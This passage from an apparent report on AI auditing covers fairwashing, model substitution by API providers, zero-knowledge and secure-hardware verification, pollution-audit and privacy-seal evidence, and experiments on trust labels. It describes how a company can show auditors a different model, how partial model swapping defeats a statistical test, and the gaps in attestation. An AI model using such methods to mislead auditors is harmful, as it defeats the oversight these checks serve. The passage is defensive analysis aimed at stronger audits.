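An auditor hired under the Illinois law can read documents that the public never sees, but she also needs to know that the model she examines is the one customers use. The pymetrics auditors assumed that the company had supplied its material in good faith. Cryptography can replace part of that assumption with proof. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a method that lets a company prove its answer to an auditor's question about a model and its training data while keeping both secret.

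### When the auditor sees a different model

"Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair to the people checking it. Suppose the bank from the first section gives its auditor an interface just for test applications. The bank's real model approves 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The bank could answer the auditor with a second model that approves 40 of every 100 women, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, and keep using the first model for real applicants. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only this interface cannot detect the switch, so she cannot tell whether the bank follows the rule with real applicants, even when the interface complies.

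A bank that wants its fake answers to look plausible will change as few of the real model's answers as it can. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers an auditor whose own data gives her some idea of what answers to expect, which can help her spot fake ones. If the ten extra women include several whom almost any lender would refuse, she has grounds for suspicion. A bank that chose borderline applicants would presumably be harder to catch.

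People who pay for access to a language model face a similar problem, because the provider can advertise one model and answer with a cheaper one. An auditor with her own copy of the advertised model can send the same prompts to both and test whether the answers could plausibly come from the same model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is meant to detect any observable difference, whether from a full replacement, extra training or a hidden instruction.

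A provider can make model substitution much harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined an earlier test, set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When a fifth of the answers came from another model, the test still raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, so it was no better than chance. Honest providers also choose their own settings for randomness and add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a provider with a single reference version can make these legitimate choices look like substitution.

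Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case of hidden changes, in which Anthropic at first intervened invisibly when users asked its model Fable about developing frontier language models. After a public outcry, the company began visibly passing such queries to another model, Opus 4.8.

All these statistical tests require a copy of the true model. If the model is confidential, the auditor would have to get the copy from the company and would need some way to know that it was genuine.

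### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets the bank publicly commit to a file without revealing it. The bank adds a secret random number to the file, runs the result through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. It is practically impossible to find another file that gives the same string, so the bank cannot change or replace the file later without being detected. Outsiders cannot work back from the string to the file, and the random number keeps them from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the string.

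The commitment fixes the file but reveals nothing about it. To prove a fact about the file to the auditor, the bank needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ZkAudit uses zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check later without contacting the bank.

To produce one, the bank writes its calculation as a large grid of numbers that must obey simple rules. Suppose one step takes the larger of two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, and records it as *c*. Two rules are enough:

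- (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, so *c* must equal *a* or *b*.
- Neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative, so *c* cannot be the smaller one.

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, only *c* = 5 satisfies both. A whole model needs an enormous number of such rules.

The auditor never sees the grid. The bank's software turns the grid and its rules into polynomials and commits to them, and the auditor's software checks them at a random point that the bank cannot predict. This works because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are 10⁷⁰ possible points, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10⁶⁴ chance of passing the check. Random masking keeps the checked values from revealing the secret numbers.

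### How ZkAudit works

Applied to the bank, the method has three steps:

1. The bank commits to every training record and publishes the commitments.
2. It trains the model, then publishes a commitment to the finished weights and proofs that training on those records produced them. A public source of randomness sets the order of the records, because a dishonest trainer can plant hidden behaviour by choosing the order.
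3. The auditor sends a question, written as a calculation on the data and weights. The bank publishes the answer with a proof that it used the data and weights from the first two steps.

The last requirement stops the bank from training on one dataset and answering questions about a cleaner one.

Suppose a regulator has banned lenders from using records from two data brokers. Each record has a source number from 0 to 100, and the banned brokers are numbers 40 and 77. For a record from source *x*, the bank must show that (*x* − 40)(*x* − 77) is not zero. It can do this by supplying a number *y* that gives 1 when multiplied by that product.

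Zero-knowledge proofs use arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by a prime number counts. Real systems use a very large prime, but this example uses 101. For a record from source 12, the product is (−28) × (−65) = 1,820, which leaves a remainder of 2. The bank supplies *y* = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. For a record from source 40, the product is 0, so no *y* works. The bank repeats this check inside the proof for every record, so the auditor never sees *x* or *y*.

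The public sees the banned list, the number of records, the commitments, the answer and the proofs. It also sees the model's architecture, or how its parts are arranged. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list revealing the architecture as a limitation. The records, their sources and the weights stay secret.

But the proof does not show that the source numbers are correct. If an employee had changed a 40 to a 12 before the bank made its commitments, the bank could still produce a valid proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a complete audit needs separate evidence that the data are genuine and that the company prepared them correctly.

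### The models and costs of 2024

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on versions of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings. Proving one training step on one example took 26 to 328 seconds for the classifier and 2 to 48 seconds for the recommender. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds or less. Replacing the usual decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, as the method does, lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of photographs.

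They also estimated the cost of four kinds of audit at cloud-computing prices:

| Audit | Question | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank an item lower than a user would expect? | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Copyright | Is any training image too similar to a rights holder's work? | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Which demographic groups appear in the training images? | $108 |
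| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings were different? | $8,456 |

The censorship audit has two prices because the auditor can choose how precisely to estimate an item's rank. To estimate it to within ε with probability 1 − δ, she needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random comparisons. At 90% confidence, she needs 600 comparisons for an error of five percentage points and 14,979 for one point. An estimate five times as precise therefore costs 25 times as much.

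The prices of the cheaper audits appear to exclude the cost of proving the training. The counterfactual audit involves training the recommender twice, so its price implies that each proof of training costs about $4,200. A company would have to pay that once before it could run a 42-cent audit, but could then run many such audits on the same model.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of an S&P 500 company. This comparison is too favorable to their method, because the $13 million pays for examining a whole company, while the $8,456 pays for answering a single question about a small model.

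### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since handled much larger models by proving less. Several systems prove only that a committed model gave a particular answer. This shows that the company didn't swap in a different model, but not how it trained the committed one. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) judged such proofs impractical for real services, citing a system that needed 803 seconds for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The same month, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

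In November 2026, Anthropic researchers and their partners released FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider would commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving took at least 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary use of the model. Checking each proof took about 17 to 21 seconds.

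*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), released the same month, can prove longer texts but doesn't keep the weights secret. Solberg reports that proving a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents. He warns that the proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an audit. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer cannot train the model to pass that test. The developer then proves the model's score, which could measure fairness or safety. The estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model was 131 seconds. That estimate adds up timings of the main operations on made-up inputs, so it doesn't yet show that anyone can audit a real model that quickly.

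| System | What the company proves | Largest model measured | Proving time | Designed to hide the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Training, then the answer to an audit question | 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per training step on one image | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on a test chosen after the commitment | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Yes |
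| FlashProve (2026) | By default, the next token after up to 1,024 others | 400 billion | 58.8 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | A whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The 58.8 seconds comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper that happens to share the Llama model's name. *Maverick* proposes a check that needs less computation. The server does no extra work, but the user's device stores 3.3 GB of data and does the checking itself.

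Solberg points out that FlashProve, by default, does not check the random choices models normally make between possible words, and that a reply the provider had cut short would pass as complete. Sable covers both, but its proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. The proof would apply to what customers receive only if the provider served them that version.

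FlashProve is also still a prototype. There are no plans to use it at Anthropic or any other laboratory, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

Proving the full training of a large model is not yet practical. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that training is a long process in which each step depends on the last. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 102 days, and large language models have far more parameters.

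Proofs are more manageable for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for a common technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a committed dataset and to rules about which records the trainer may use, as in the data-broker example. But a proof about the fine-tuning would not reveal whether the original model was trained on a banned broker's records.

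### Running the test inside secure hardware

A company can also keep its model secret by letting an auditor test it inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The auditor then sends the encrypted test to the protected environment, and the company sends its encrypted model. The company never sees the test questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The environment runs the test, and the hardware signs a certificate that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The certificate goes into a public log. Later, a customer can receive each answer with a certificate showing that it came from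 the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B and ran three common tests of 500 prompts each. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. Running the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as ordinary use on a graphics processor, and was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times with graphics processors that support secure computing.

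*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that several smaller providers already offer secure hardware commercially, and that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing a similar service. The hardware is mainly meant to keep customers' prompts private, but auditors can also use the hardware's certificates to check which code ran on a given day.

### What the reader still has to trust

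Readers can rely on a ZkAudit proof without taking the company's word or an auditor's, but they have to trust the software that checks the proof and the mathematics behind it, which rests on standard assumptions that experts have examined closely. The version Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested also depends on secret random numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure if at least one participant was honest.

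The software may be the weaker part. FlashProve's developers wrote a machine-checked proof that their protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no formal check. A bug there should not make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

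With secure hardware, readers have to trust the manufacturer and, in the prototype, Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. These attacks matter for an audit because the company may own the building where the machine stands. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. A false result would then require several failures, but a single compromised machine could still leak the model.

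Some faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company commit to a model's internal calculations and reveal a small part of them. Making the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method's guarantee depends on the assumption that a substitute model's internal values would differ enough to be detected.

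*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which readers want to rely on cryptography alone and be able to recheck the evidence. It recommends checking a sample for systems that handle a constant stream of requests. This seems sensible at current prices, since a bank could more easily afford one expensive proof a year than a 72-fold increase in the cost of every decision. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level, at which checks must work even against a deceptive company, would need tools of this kind.

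Most loan applicants could not judge any of this, but a journalist or a rival bank could run the checking software without permission. In contrast, nobody outside pymetrics can repeat what its auditors did with the confidential code. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured cost and accuracy but did not test whether a proof would make anyone trust a company more.

### What a proof cannot settle

A bank can commit to stolen records, and its proof that it trained on them will be as valid as if it had collected them lawfully. The method also doesn't protect against "data poisoning", in which someone plants misleading records before training. If the bank's records leave out applicants it turned away, the proof will still be valid even though the dataset is unrepresentative.

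A ZkAudit proof also doesn't show that the bank uses the committed model to make its decisions. To show that, the bank would need to supply a second proof with each decision. A refused applicant could then check that the committed model had produced her score, even if the bank had since replaced that model. She would still have to confirm that the proof used her correct income and credit history.

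The pymetrics case shows how much the value of an audit depends on what it tests. With a method like ZkAudit, the company could have proved that each of its models satisfied the four-fifths rule on its group of past players, including the models customised for clients, which the auditors excluded. But the proofs would have shared the audit's other limits, so pymetrics could have had a valid proof for every model and still have produced the racial gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

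An auditor who can explore the data may also notice things she didn't think to ask about. The pymetrics auditors worked directly with the records and found that Black players tended to have more missing data. With ZkAudit, someone would have had to suspect this first and specify a calculation to check it. An auditor would still need meeting minutes and interviews to learn why the bank chose its definition of fairness.

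The secrecy also has limits, because a zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer. One answer about whether a named person is in the training data reveals little, but a million could reveal the bank's customer list, so the bank would have a good reason to refuse some questions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect companies to decline audits that would expose their data. The method also doesn't oblige a company to answer a question that is embarrassing but exposes no secrets.

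## When the audited party pays: pollution audits in Gujarat and web privacy seals

Most audit reports rely on the word of an auditor whom the audited company chose and paid. Checking whether such a report is true requires someone independent to examine the same thing again and compare the results. This has rarely been done for AI audits, but economists did it for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they also tested a remedy. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School did something similar for privacy seals on websites.

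### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. They could audit a factory for at most three years in a row.

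Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost of a proper audit at about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study. Factories paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements. An honest auditor who charged the full cost would have lost business to one who wrote down a number just below the legal limit.

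Working with the Board, the economists took all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
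- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Nobody had warned the auditors of those plants that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

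### What the second measurements showed

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke. The re-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that band. If factories had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the re-checks would have clustered there too.

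Across all the pollutants, Duflo and colleagues' estimates imply the following:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors' particulate readings still clustered below the limit more than the re-check readings did.

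Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. So the improvement came at least partly from firms responding to different incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

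However, the share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but not necessarily enough to comply. This fits how the Board punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above the limit.

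### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

The experiment cannot show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them together. Testing the reforms separately would have required many more plants, and Duflo and colleagues thought that some would achieve little alone. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could still invent the readings. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, factories could still seek out lenient ones.

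There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. But all the auditors in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

A later laboratory experiment separated two of the other elements, who chooses the auditor and who pays. In Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, volunteers played suppliers and the auditors who judged their labour and social practices. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about a supplier and decided whether to report good practices. According to the paper's online appendix, auditors gave a good report 74% of the time when the supplier chose and paid them, 60% when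 it paid but did not choose them, and 64% when it did neither. Suppliers also favoured auditors with a record of good reports.

This suggests that choosing the auditor does more damage than paying the auditor. But the evidence is modest. The volunteers averaged about 20 years old, and none had a business to keep running. In a second study, the shares were 69%, 64% and 62%, and the raw difference was significant only when the evidence pointed fairly strongly to bad practices.

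If the result holds outside the laboratory, it matters for AI, where independence rules often focus on money. Illinois and the EU both forbid fees that depend on the audit's outcome, but let the company pick its auditor. An auditor on a fixed fee may still hope that the company will choose it again next year. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but it also needs OpenAI to invite it back.

Gujarat adopted most of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the Board began in January 2015 to assign auditors at random, set their fees in advance and have academic auditors re-check their work. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among these changes, although it is the part of the reform with the clearest separate evidence. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025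 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. Judging by the laboratory evidence, that gap is less serious than letting factories choose their auditors would have been.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

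From the late 1990s, websites could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display a seal showing that they met its privacy standards. The seal was also meant to make regulation less necessary. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without a TRUSTe seal among roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when he accounted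 for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail such tests.

Edelman attributed the result to adverse selection. Websites decided whether to apply for a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. A bad site could therefore get a seal about as easily as a good one, and might have more to gain from looking safe. TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, since it earned a fee for each seal and nothing for a refusal. It revoked only two seals in its first ten years. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

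TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. TRUSTe may have improved many sites and still certified a worse group than average, because worse sites applied. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to the behaviour most visitors would care about, but not that the certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

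The FTC (2015) approved a final settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly re-checks of certified companies between 2006 and 2013. The complaint supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe checked too little, though it does not address who applied for seals. "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers," the agency said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

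A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and pass a detailed evaluation. In Edelman's data, only three of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance, but there was no sign that BBBOnLine's seal attracted untrustworthy sites the way TRUSTe's did. However, its strictness kept the programme small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 seals, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

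### How far a favourable report should move belief

How much a reader should learn from a favourable report depends on how often auditors pass bad systems as well as good ones. Let *p* be the reader's initial estimate of the chance that a system is sound, *a* the share of sound systems that auditors pass, and *b* the share of unsound systems that they pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a pass is sound is

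*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is 70% likely to be sound, and auditors pass 95% of sound systems. If they also pass 80% of unsound ones, then out of 1,000 such systems they pass 665 sound ones and 240 unsound ones, and a pass raises the reader's estimate from 70% to only about 73%. If they instead pass 20% of unsound systems, they pass only 60 unsound ones, and a pass, perhaps reported in the same words, raises the estimate to about 92%.

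A failing report from a lenient auditor is still informative. In the first case, auditors fail 35 sound systems and 60 unsound ones, so a failure lowers the estimated chance that a system is sound from 70% to about 37%. The stricter auditors fail 35 sound systems and 240 unsound ones, so a failure lowers it to about 13%.

The Gujarat figures are close to these invented ones. Under the old system, 55.7% of readings were within the limit, but auditors reported 84.5% as within it. Even if auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, a report of compliance was true at most 66% of the time (55.7 divided by 84.5). The same calculation gives at most 92% under the reformed system. For particulates alone, the old auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant when 41% were. A favourable report was therefore true at most 44% of the time, which is so close to the 41% of plants that complied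 that the Board would have learned almost nothing from it.

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so *b* was larger than *a*. A visitor who knew this and saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

For most AI audits, nobody knows *b*. To estimate it, someone would have to find unsound systems by other means and count how many had passed the audit. A high pass rate isn't enough to estimate *b*, because the auditors could be lenient or most of the systems could be good.

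### Which safeguards carry over to AI

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, looked for lessons for AI in other kinds of audits, from company accounts to restaurant kitchens. They concluded that, ideally, companies should neither choose nor directly pay their auditors. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay. They credit the Gujarat improvement to the change in payment, though the experiment could not isolate its effect. Their advice doesn't depend on that claim. They also cite research showing that car owners pick lenient inspectors when they can choose.

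Assigning auditors at random would suit New York's hiring audits fairly well, because the calculation is standard, many firms can do it, and the city could set a fee. It would be harder for frontier AI. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms a year did much the same job, but only a few organisations can test an advanced model for deception, and a lottery might give that test to a specialist in biological risks. A public body could choose auditors by expertise instead, which would still take the choice away from the company.

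AI auditors may also need longer appointments than Gujarat's, because they have to learn how a complicated company works. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on how often to replace auditors. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had visited before, but auditors become more expert as they get to know a client.

The engineering colleges could re-check an audit by visiting a plant unannounced and sampling its chimney emissions, but someone re-checking an audit of a confidential model usually needs the company's permission. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. For example, the US standards institute NIST tests face-recognition systems through a special interface that protects the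 companies' models.

Even with full access, a model's safety is harder to re-measure than pollution because it has no unit, legal limit or standard method of measurement. Particulates have all three, including a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The safety failures that matter most may also be rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 conversations, and an auditor who tested nothing reports that it never does. A re-check of 1,000 conversations would find no failure about 90% of the time and seem to confirm the report. The re-check would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

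Honest evaluators may also disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent, which is one argument for accrediting AI auditors. Until evaluators agree on methods, differences between two safety assessments will be weak evidence that either team was careless or dishonest.

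This makes the accuracy bonus the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Paying evaluators for matching a second team would reward agreement, even if it came from both teams using the same flawed test. The bonus would make more sense for narrow claims that a second auditor can reproduce, such as an impact ratio calculated from the same applicants' records, a score on a fixed set of questions for a fixed version of a model, or whether a company kept the logs it said it kept. The New York Comptroller's review of published hiring audits was a simple check of this kind.

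Better reports also need someone to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants that filed audits, so factories had reason to fear an accurate reading. Local Law 144 imposes no consequence for a bad impact ratio. Raji and colleagues recommend a register of all AI audit results, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants, so that regulators learn of bad results and companies cannot hide them.

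## Experiments on whether audits make people trust AI

Companies that commission audits usually hope to reassure their customers, and several research teams have tested since 2023 whether audits do this. In most of their experiments, volunteers read about an imaginary AI system, learn that it has earned a certification label (a mark for systems that pass an audit), and say how much they trust it. The label usually raises trust, but there is much less evidence on whether people end up trusting the systems that deserve it, and almost none on what they do afterwards.

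### Measuring more than average trust

Suppose volunteers rate ten AI systems from 0 to 100. Five are sound and five are not, but the volunteers can't tell which, so they give every system 60. An honest auditor then publishes a report on each system, and the ratings change to 75 for the sound systems and 40 for the others. Average trust falls from 60 to 57.5, but the gap between sound and unsound systems grows from 0 to 35 points. If a lenient auditor had passed all ten and every rating had risen to 70, average trust would have gone up by ten points, but the gap would still be zero.

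Researchers who measure only average trust would count the lenient auditor as a success and the honest one as a failure. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness calls for measuring calibrated trust, so researchers have to vary the quality of the systems or the audits and check whether trust ratings change accordingly. They also have to measure behaviour separately, because people may avoid a hiring tool they say they trust, or use one they distrust because they need the job.

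### A Swiss label, before and after

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used a real label from outside AI, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To get the label for a digital service, a company asks for an audit. Outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", and a separate committee reviews their report. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

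The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it, read about the label, and rated the same systems again as if they had been given the label.

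| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases are modest, though far too large to be chance. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which are conventionally small to medium. Those figures appear to be the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of the original ratings instead gives about 0.18 to 0.30. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. Willingness to use the hiring tool rose much more, from 36 to 64, but only 66 people had chosen it.

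The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the label, so it is unclear how much the ratings would have changed if people had answered twice without seeing it. Between the two ratings, participants also answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many could probably guess what the researchers expected by the second rating. The Swiss Digital Initiative contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, though the researchers state that they designed, analysed and wrote up the study independently.

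In the interviews, 11 of the 12 participants understood the label's security criterion roughly as its designers intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. That criterion covers equal treatment of users, the main subject of New York's hiring audits. Interviewees also noticed that the label omitted the AI's accuracy, and some worried that it could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

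### With a label and without one

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed the main weakness of the Swiss survey by assigning people at random to see a label or not. They ran three experiments with imaginary systems, starting with "MyJob", which decides whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Participants used seven-point scales to rate "cognitive" trust (whether the system is competent), "affective" trust (whether it is well-meaning and has integrity) and their intention to use such systems.

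A simple label stated that the system was trustworthy. A more detailed version also listed the Expert Group's seven requirements. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one:

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
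| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | Same experiment | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, mostly in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The effects were in the same direction but varied in size. The simple label had about twice the effect on cognitive trust in the second experiment as in the first, although the researchers used the same imaginary system and recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, whose participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, the detailed label had less than a third of its effect in the second. The third result, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 times the spread of the ratings, is the best guide to the general public and is still larger than the Swiss one.

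Part of that difference may come from the wording. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". This kept both groups equally aware that such labels existed. But companies rarely advertise that their products lack a label, so the difference may combine the benefit of having a label with a penalty for openly lacking one.

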